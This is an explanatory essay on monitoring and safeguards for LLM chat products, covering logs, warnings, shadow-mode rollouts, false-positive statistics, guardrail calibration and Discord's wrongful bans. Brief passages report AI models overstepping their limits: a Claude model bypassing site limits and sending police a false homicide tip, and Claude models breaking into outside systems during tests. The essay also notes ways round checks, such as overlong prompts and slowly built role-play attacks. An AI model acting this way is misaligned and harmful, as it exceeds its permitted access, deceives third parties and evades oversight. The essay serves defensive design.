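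Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes moving Fable 5 chats to a more cautious model. This changes the answer, so it works more like a partial block than a log or warning.

Ending the chat can be a weak safeguard, even though it seems the most severe of these responses. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in rare cases of persistent abuse. Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions* quotes the condition that Claude may do this only "as a last resort", after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. The user can't send more messages in that conversation. But they can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and try again, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations*.

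Letting users edit earlier messages matters for attacks that build up slowly. A user who has spent 20 turns getting Claude to play a character could go back to turn 19, change one sentence and keep most of the conversation that set up the character. If he opens a new chat instead, he loses that context, but his session score also resets to zero unless the operator keeps totals per account.

Anthropic designed the conversation-ending feature mainly for model welfare, in case AI systems have interests that deserve protection, rather than to protect people. In tests before release, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 showed apparent distress with users who sought harmful content and tended to end such conversations when it could. Given that purpose, it would be unfair to call the feature a failed safeguard because abusive users can return, but a developer who copies it to prevent misuse should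 expect little from it.

*Anthropic’s Claude can now end ‘persistently harmful or abusive’ conversations* (2025) reports that Anthropic told Claude not to end conversations when users show signs of self-harm. This exception also makes sense, because closing the chat might end the only conversation in which a person in danger was being urged to get help.

### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with a confidence above 90%. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, and that despite the flags, OpenAI never ended a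 conversation or alerted anyone.

OpenAI denied responsibility for his death in its formal answer that November. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had violated OpenAI's terms by bypassing the safeguards. No court had then decided whether the allegations were true.

If both sides' counts are right, the system recorded hundreds of flags and suggested seeking help more than 100 times, but neither prevented the harm. Such suggestions may still be useful, because nobody knows what would have happened without them, and the people they help don't appear in lawsuits. The alleged flags are better evidence about how to design a log. A steep rise in one person's weekly count is easy to compute and hard to dismiss, even if any single flag could be a mistake. A rule that called in a trained reviewer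 after ten flagged messages in a week would have triggered before the alleged rate reached 20 per week.

Such a rule would need many reviewers. In October 2025, OpenAI initially estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. At five minutes per person, reviewing their conversations would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time reviewers. A large company could afford this, but reviewers would also need someone to contact and a way to reach them. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify a parent if a teenager with a linked account seems to be in acute distress. The parent may be nearby, but the notifications can't help teenagers whose accounts aren't linked.

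### Reading the log in time

How much harm a log prevents depends on several things besides detection. Suppose an attacker's operation would last T days and do the same amount of harm each day, and staff act on day D, before it ends. The expected share of harm prevented is then

d × v × a × (1 − D/T)

where d is the chance that the monitor flags the operation, v the chance that somebody reads the flag, and a the chance that the resulting action works. For simplicity, the formula treats these as independent.

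Suppose a fraud would run for 60 days and do harm at a steady rate. A monitor catches 80% of such frauds, staff read half of the flags, and closing the account works 80% of the time. Staff act after 15 days, when 75% of the harm can still be prevented. Logging then prevents 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 24%, of the harm. Perfect detection would raise this to 30%, acting on the first day to about 31%, and reading every flag to 48%. In this example, the operator should hire reviewers before it buys a better classifier.

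A single dangerous answer may cause harm within an hour, so staff who read the log the next morning can only protect later customers, by correcting the assistant's instructions.

A record of a model's actions can go unreviewed for weeks. In July 2026, during Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks on real web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, and that the police department called the delay unacceptable. By then, an automatic check at the department had limited the harm by marking the tip as spam, and the department never sent it to its crime centre.

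Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. The scan missed another set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Ryan, the company has since added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection, which suggests that it no longer considers later review sufficient for those tests.

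Sometimes flagged traffic isn't logged at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that turned off both the blocking of dangerous replies and the logging of flagged traffic, so no reviewer heard about it. About 50,000 contractors had this access. Anthropic later had to run Claude Sonnet 5 over what they had written, which was possible only because it still had the raw transcripts. A developer who turns off a block for testing should check that logging still works, because the log matters most when the block is off.

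### Evidence that could settle the question

Providers could answer much of this question with records they already have. For each account they close, they could publish the time from the first flag to the closure, how many harmful replies the user received in between, and whether the same person came back. They could also report detection rates separately for conversations in which the model helped. If most closures came within a day of the first flag and few users returned, that would be strong evidence that logs prevent harm. If the typical delay were two months, logs would be useful mainly for investigations.

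A developer could measure both the benefits of warnings and the harm from false positives by randomly assigning flagged sessions to receive a silent log entry, a warning or a checkable question. The developer would then compare how many sessions in each group broke the policy. The test would need a harm that staff can reverse, such as customers claiming more goodwill credit than the policy allows. Staff should count every session in its original group, including those where the customer gave up after the warning, because the warning may have prevented a violation. The developer would need about 290 flagged sessions in each group to detect a fall in violations from 30% to 20%, and should follow the same customers for several months because a warning that works in the first week may not work by the tenth.

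It would be unethical to withhold help at random from people who may be suicidal, but researchers could compare banners that all offer help, such as one that only shows a phone number and one that offers to start the call, and ask people who agree to take part what they did next. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* proposes a broader system, modelled on the monitoring of medicines after approval, in which users donate their conversations. Because this system doesn't need the provider's permission, it could also find harmful conversations that the provider's own monitor never flagged. However, donors are unlikely to be typical users, and the people harmed most may be unable to donate.

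## Can a staged rollout show that an automatic session action is safe?

When logs and warnings come too late, a developer may want a high session score to pause a tool or close a chat without waiting for staff. Mishra puts such actions last in the rollout, after hard limits, session logging, notices inside internal tools and thresholds tuned on real traffic. He doesn't say how a developer would know whether a stage has gone well enough to start the next, or badly enough to go back.

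The table below adds such conditions for the camping shop. It also splits Mishra's last stage in two, so that a session action reaches a small share of customers first. The numbers are proposals, and an application with other risks would need different ones.

| Stage | Question | Measure | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Do the rules refuse only what they should? | Refusals by rule, complaints | Two weeks pass without a refusal that staff would reverse | A limit stops ordinary customers |
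| Logging with random session codes | Is the record complete and correct? | Share of turns logged, scores of planted test sessions | 99.9% of turns appear and every planted score is right | Entries go missing or private text appears in the log |
| Notices to staff | Do flags lead staff to harmful sessions? | Harmful share of flagged and of random sessions | Flagged sessions are harmful at least five times as often | Staff stop opening the notices |
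| Thresholds in shadow mode | How many harmless sessions would the action hit? | False-positive rate on new sessions, by subject | The 95% upper bound is below the ceiling for that action | The check keeps misfiring on the same thing |
| Action for 5% of accounts | Does the action work, and can staff undo it? | Mistaken actions, time to restoration | Staff undo every mistake within an hour | One restoration fails, or mistakes exceed the ceiling |
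| Wider use | Do the results last? | Monthly reviewed samples, comparison with untreated accounts | Each increase in coverage passes the same tests | The model, policy or formula changes |

"Going back" usually means returning to the previous stage, but after a change of model it means returning to shadow mode, because the old measurements come from a different system. The first stage can use a shadow period too. A week of counting messages without refusing any would have revealed the 200 employees behind one internet address before the rate limit stopped half of their messages.

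Staff write the planted sessions in the second stage themselves and work out their scores by hand. One could contain three refusals followed by four answers, and another could begin in a new browser tab to test the anchor. These sessions matter because any gap in the log also affects later stages. If the software crashes on long chats and fails to record them, the shop will measure its false-positive rate on short chats only.

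### Log-only modes and failed checks

Many products let a developer run a check without enforcing it. AWS can count excess requests without stopping them, and Microsoft can annotate a message without blocking it. Grafana's *Set up guards* describes a similar choice in the company's monitoring software, where a guard checks each request before it goes to the model. If the content fails the check, the guard either denies the request or "warns", which here means it logs the failure and lets the request through. Staff can see how many requests matched each guard over the last 24 hours and open some of the conversations, then switch the same guard from warn to deny.

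Shadow mode records verdicts without acting on them, so it doesn't show whether customers whose chats are closed would start another one, complain or leave. It can also overcount actions. If the system would have closed a chat at turn 4 but the chat continues to turn 20, the check may fire six more times, so the shop should count only the first flag in each session.

The developer also has to decide what happens when a check can't return a result, such as when its server is down. A system that fails open lets the request through, and one that fails closed refuses it. By default, Grafana's guards wait up to five seconds and then fail open, although the developer can make them fail closed. Grafana's redaction of stored conversations, which removes text such as Social Security numbers, fails closed. If it can't load its rules, it uses the last ones it loaded, or rejects the record if there are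 none. That makes sense because the application can resend a rejected record, but can't easily remove a secret from every copy of a log.

If the server for a guard on live messages is unreachable 0.1% of the time, failing closed would refuse about one harmless message in 1,000, twice as many as a classifier with a 0.05% false-positive rate. Failing open would let through about one in 1,000 of the harmful messages the guard would otherwise have stopped, a negligible number compared with what most classifiers miss anyway. The calculation changes if an attacker can deliberately overload the guard. A refund limit should therefore fail closed, while a drift score should fail open and log the failure.

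### How many quiet sessions are enough

Let p be a check's true false-positive rate. If the check treats n harmless sessions independently, the chance that it flags none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. No false alarm in 1,000 harmless sessions supports a bound of 0.3%, and no false alarm in 6,000 supports one of 0.05%. The bound rises quickly with each false alarm:

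| False alarms in 6,000 harmless sessions | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 0.10% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

A good check can easily fail this test. If its actual false-alarm rate is 0.02%, well below a 0.05% ceiling, it will average 1.2 false alarms in 6,000 sessions and has only a 30% chance of producing none. With 24,000 sessions, the shop could accept up to six false alarms with the same confidence, and this check would pass about 79% of the time.

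The shop should choose the number of sessions before it starts. A check with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 0.05% has a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 6,000 sessions, so a developer who keeps restarting the count will eventually see it pass. A restart is fair only if the developer has changed the check.

The bound also assumes that the sessions are independent and drawn from the traffic the check will face. If 6,000 sessions come from 300 regular customers, and the check either always or never misfires on a given customer, the shop has tested only 300 independent cases and the bound is 1%. Likewise, if 300 of the sessions are about outdoor cooking, the bound for those sessions is 1%, even if the overall misfire rate is very low.

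With 1,000 sessions a month, the camping shop would need six months to reach 6,000 sessions and two years to reach 24,000. It will probably change its model before then. It is more practical to start with an action that does little damage and tolerate more mistakes. If the shop can accept a false-positive rate of 0.5% for asking customers to confirm an order number, it needs about 600 quiet sessions, or 18 days.

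### Thresholds set on other people's conversations

Collecting that many sessions is slow. Taking a threshold from a benchmark is faster, but that threshold can fail badly on ordinary chats. Mishra and colleagues first set a threshold for their weighted sum on CoSafe, where the attacks are longer than the comparison conversations. At that threshold, the sum flagged all 120 ordinary ShareGPT chats they tried.

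They later set thresholds for their learned model on synthetic sessions with five threat types, aiming to catch 90% of the attacks, and applied those thresholds to 1,000 ordinary chats. They then used the chats to choose new thresholds. They did this for both the plain model and the version with a penalty for encoding a session's threat type.

| Model | Source of threshold | Threshold | Ordinary chats flagged | Synthetic attacks caught |
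|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Synthetic sessions | 0.509 | 80% | 90% |
| Plain | Ordinary chats | 0.774 | 1% or fewer | 64% |
| With penalty | Synthetic sessions | 0.476 | 100% | 90% |
| With penalty | Ordinary chats | 0.492 | 0% | 100% |

Mishra and colleagues call the last row their cleanest operating point and recommend it for production. The row can't be right as printed, because raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 can't catch more attacks if the scores stay the same. The 90% may be a target they set on other sessions rather than a result on the test sessions. But with 200 attacks in the test set, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference between 90% and 100%.

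The 0% is not an independent result either, since the developer used the same 1,000 chats to choose the threshold and to test it. Any score gives no false alarms on a sample if the developer sets the threshold above the sample's highest value. If the score was fixed beforehand, the 3/n bound still applies to a threshold just above that value, so fewer than 0.3% of similar chats should exceed it. But 0.3% is six times the 0.05% ceiling, and the bound doesn't hold if the developer also used the chats to choose between models.

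A more practical worry is that all 1,000 chats scored between 0.476 and 0.492, so a shift of less than 0.02 could take the system from flagging nobody to flagging everybody. Reply length is one of the model's inputs, so an update that made the assistant a little wordier might cause such a shift.

Thresholds set on synthetic data can also be too high. The synthetic threshold that caught only 20.7% of the human-written CoSafe attacks flagged 1.8% of ordinary chats. Catching 90% of those attacks would have meant flagging about 16% of ordinary chats. Recalibrating on ordinary chats controls false alarms, but it can't show how many real attacks a check will catch.

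The shop should choose its threshold on one part of its shadow traffic and test it on another, keeping each customer's sessions in a single part. It also needs separate attack sessions, preferably written by people who haven't seen the score.

### Disagreement is not an error rate

When a developer updates a check that already acts, shadow mode shows how often the new version disagrees with the old one. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Persona Guardrail* against reading this disagreement rate as an error rate. They describe a guardrail for Uber's customer-facing agents. For each agent, developers list what users may ask and what the agent may answer, and a language model decides whether each message or reply fits the lists.

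A change to the lists goes through these steps:

1. Developers edit a copy, so the active policy stays as it is.
2. They test the copy on clear-cut cases, attacks and real traffic that they didn't use to write the change.
3. A person reviews the result.
4. The copy runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic.
5. It acts on a limited share of traffic, then on all of it.

Every step after the edit uses the same frozen copy of the policy, so users get the version that passed the tests. If something goes wrong, the previous copy stays active or is restored. This is much safer than a settings page where someone can change a threshold between testing and launch.

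Pal and colleagues estimate errors by giving a stronger model the agent's boundary and the interaction, but not the guardrail's decision. People then judge the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree, because both can make the same mistake.

Suppose the guardrail and the judge disagree on 200 of 10,000 interactions, and human reviewers find that the guardrail was wrong in 80 of them. The reviewers also read 500 of the 9,800 agreements and find that both models were wrong in five. That implies about 98 shared mistakes across all the agreements, so the guardrail made about 178 mistakes in total, an error rate of 1.8%. Reviewing only the disagreements would have given 0.8%. The raw disagreement rate of 2% is close to 1.8% by coincidence, since it would still be 2% if the guardrail had been right in all 200 cases.

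Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production, but doesn't say how many interactions these rates are based on. On the synthetic benchmark in the same paper, the best set of lists wrongly blocked 3.6% of harmless items, so the benchmark was a poor predictor of the false-block rate in live traffic.

A further 2.1% of production prompts are too long for the guardrail, which rejects them before the model reads them. If the application treats these rejections as refusals, the number of requests blocked for length is more than twice the number of reported false blocks. If it lets these prompts through, an attacker can bypass the check with a very long message.

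This is good evidence that a large company can run the whole sequence for a single-turn check. Pal and colleagues exclude multi-turn attacks from their claims and leave whole-conversation checks to future work.

### A month without an alarm

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, reports a shadow phase for a tool that reads the daily output of an LLM agent. The tool looks for internal errors that the agent has turned into plausible text, such as an error page that becomes a report about a crisis. It doesn't judge users, but deciding when it may start to act is the same problem.

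On the first production run, a rule against repetitive filler flagged star ratings, which about ten of the agent's sources repeat for good reason. It would have misfired every day. Wu corrected the rule that day, and the tool then ran in shadow mode for 26 days without an alarm. After Wu let it affect quality scores and send alerts, it ran for another 12 observed days without an alarm.

The first run strongly supports shadow mode, because one day exposed a mistake that offline tests had missed. The 26 days without an alarm are weaker evidence. If the days are independent, they support an upper bound of about 11% on the daily chance of a false alarm, which would still allow about one every nine days. Precision is undefined when there are no alarms, and Wu reports it as undefined, having promised in advance not to present a lack of alarms as success.

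A check that nobody has connected is also silent. Before switching the tool on, Wu found that its launcher never loaded the file containing the mode setting, so setting it to "on" would have left it in shadow mode indefinitely. On the first day of enforcement, an audit found that the software added verdicts after it had already built the scoring prompt, so they could not have changed any score, even though the daily report labeled them as doing so. Wu also found that automated tests had been writing invented failures into the real score history for about two months.

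Grafana's guards could produce the same kind of silence, because an application doesn't call them until its developer enables a setting that is off by default. The shop could detect this by planting sessions every day that should trigger a pause. If one doesn't, the shop can't treat a lack of alerts on its dashboard as evidence that sessions are safe. Wu runs a similar check offline by disabling each detector in turn and confirming that the old incident it should catch then gets through.

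Wu wrote down the conditions for going live before reading the shadow data. The tool had to have no unfixed recurring misfires, cost almost nothing on clean days, and have either one confirmed catch or a clean window. It went live on the clean window, without having caught anything in production. That is reasonable for a tool that only alerts its owner and can be switched back with one setting. The shop should require catches before it closes customers' chats, because even one mistaken closure is unjustified if the check never finds anything.

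### What an action hides

Once a system acts, staff lose some of the evidence they used to judge it. If the shop closes a chat at turn 4, nobody learns whether the customer would have asked for the repairer's phone number at turn 5 or asked about tent pegs. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe. Treating every closed chat as a confirmed attack makes the problem worse, since each mistake then counts as evidence for the score.

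A partial solution is to leave a small random share of flagged sessions alone and have staff read them. Suppose a larger shop has 100,000 sessions in a month and flags 400. It takes no action in 40 of these, and staff find 24 harmful. The precision is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 74%, so the 400 flags include about 240 harmful sessions.

Staff also need to read some of the 99,600 unflagged sessions. If they read 1,000 at random and find two harmful ones, the check missed an estimated 200, and its detection rate is about 55%. Because this estimate is based on only two harmful sessions, the true number of misses could be anywhere from about 24 to 720, which would put the detection rate between 25% and 91%. The shop could narrow this range by reading more of the sessions just below the threshold, provided it weights them correctly when it estimates the total.

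Flagged sessions can be left alone when they involve goodwill credit, but not when they involve advice about gas stoves. If a check withholds a single reply, staff can read that reply and decide whether the block was right without anyone having been at risk. If the chat is closed, they can't review the rest of the conversation because it never took place. This is one reason to prefer withholding replies to closing chats when the harm is serious.

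The first session actions should be ones staff can undo. The shop might start by pausing the refund tool and passing the request to staff. A wrongly flagged customer can keep chatting and gets her refund a little later.

A staged rollout should assign the action by account, so that the same customer doesn't meet different rules on different days. The shop's check flagged 78 of 1,000 sessions, so applying the action to 5% of accounts would produce about four actions a month. That is enough to find out whether the pause works and whether staff can lift it, but far too few to show that pausing prevents harm, which would again require about 290 flagged sessions in each group. After the small trial, the shop could collect that many in seven or eight months by applying the action to half of its accounts.

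### Discord's bans

A check can be accurate enough for the planned action while the software carries out a different one. This happened at the messaging service Discord, in a system that compares uploaded images, not LLM conversations, with known harmful material. In a statement quoted by the news site GMX, Discord acknowledged that such matching gives false positives, so a flag should only pause the user's uploads until a staff member has reviewed it. From May 2026, a bug caused the system to ban the account instead.

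Discord's co-founder Stanislav Vishnevskiy said about 200 users were wrongly banned over one weekend in July and 8,000 more since May, which is consistent with the total of around 8,200 in Washenko (2026), *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*. The weekend's bans involved images that looked like grids. Users blamed images such as spreadsheets, chessboards and Minecraft inventory screens, according to 楊 (2026), *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行*. The system had treated these users as though they had shared child abuse material.

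LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* attributes the bans to a glitch that bypassed human review. According to 楊, a second bug kept accounts locked after reviewers had cleared the images. Measuring the reviewers' accuracy would not have revealed this second bug, because their decisions could be right and still have no effect.

The usual rates would not have revealed the bug either. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the mistaken bans affected about 0.004% of them. The eight thousand bans since May average more than 100 a day, so the weekend was not unusual, and an alarm for sudden increases would probably not have gone off.

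An exact rule would have worked much better. Discord could count the accounts that are still banned an hour after a reviewer cleared them. The count should be zero, so a single case is enough to stop the system. The camping shop could do the same for refund tools that remain paused after staff have released them, and for any action that the current rollout stage doesn't permit. Gamereactor's *Discord unbans around 200 users affected by a bug* reports that Discord promised safeguards so that this "can't quietly happen again", and such checks would serve that purpose.

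### Appeals and restoration

*Your AI Just Banned 8,000 People Who Did Nothing Wrong*, an opinion piece from the design company ZURB, argues that developers should first build a way to correct mistakes, with reversible actions, quick review by a person, and a message that tells the user when the company has fixed the mistake. ZURB would not let software alone make a decision that the company can't undo within hours. This is a good rule for bans and closed chats, but it is too strict for withholding one dangerous reply, because the customer can ask again or phone the shop.

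Undoing a session action takes more than removing a block:

1. The customer sees what the shop has paused and how to ask for a review, without seeing the score.
2. A member of staff reads the conversation and decides.
3. If the action was a mistake, the software restores the conversation, the tools and any unfinished refund.
4. It resets the session score and removes the false flag from the account's record.
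5. The shop tells the customer and adds the case to its count of false positives.

The fourth step is easy to forget, but if the score stays above the threshold, the customer's next message will trigger the same action again. Before any customer's session is paused, staff should trigger and reverse a pause on their own accounts, including once while the scoring server is down.

Platformer's *Inside Discord's reform movement for banned users* describes an earlier review in which Discord found that a three-strikes policy punished minor and major violations equally and did nothing to rehabilitate users. A chatbot that closes a session after three flags of any kind would also ignore severity, counting three drift alarms about camping stoves as heavily as three attempts to get someone's address.

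### A trial with the conditions written first

No session score went through every stage of a rollout in these cases. Uber's guardrail checks single turns, Wu's tool never fired after its first run, and Mishra and colleagues tested their model on benchmarks and public chats. A convincing trial would need an operator with enough traffic, or several small operators that use the same check and pool their results.

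The operators would publish the score, the action, the limit on mistakes and the stopping conditions before anyone read the shadow data. They would choose the threshold on one set of sessions and test it on at least 24,000 others, with planted attacks throughout. For a harm that staff can reverse, the operators would then randomly assign accounts to either the action or logging alone. Reviewers who couldn't see the scores would label flagged and unflagged sessions from both groups. The operators would report how many violations the action prevented, how many harmless customers it affected, and how long each of those customers waited for staff to undo it.

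The trial should continue through at least two updates of the underlying model, with the threshold unchanged. If the false-positive rate stayed below the ceiling, a developer could reasonably rely on one careful rollout for some time. If the rate jumped after each update, the developer would have to return the check to shadow mode for every new model, and a developer who needs six months to collect 6,000 sessions might never be able to take it out of shadow mode.
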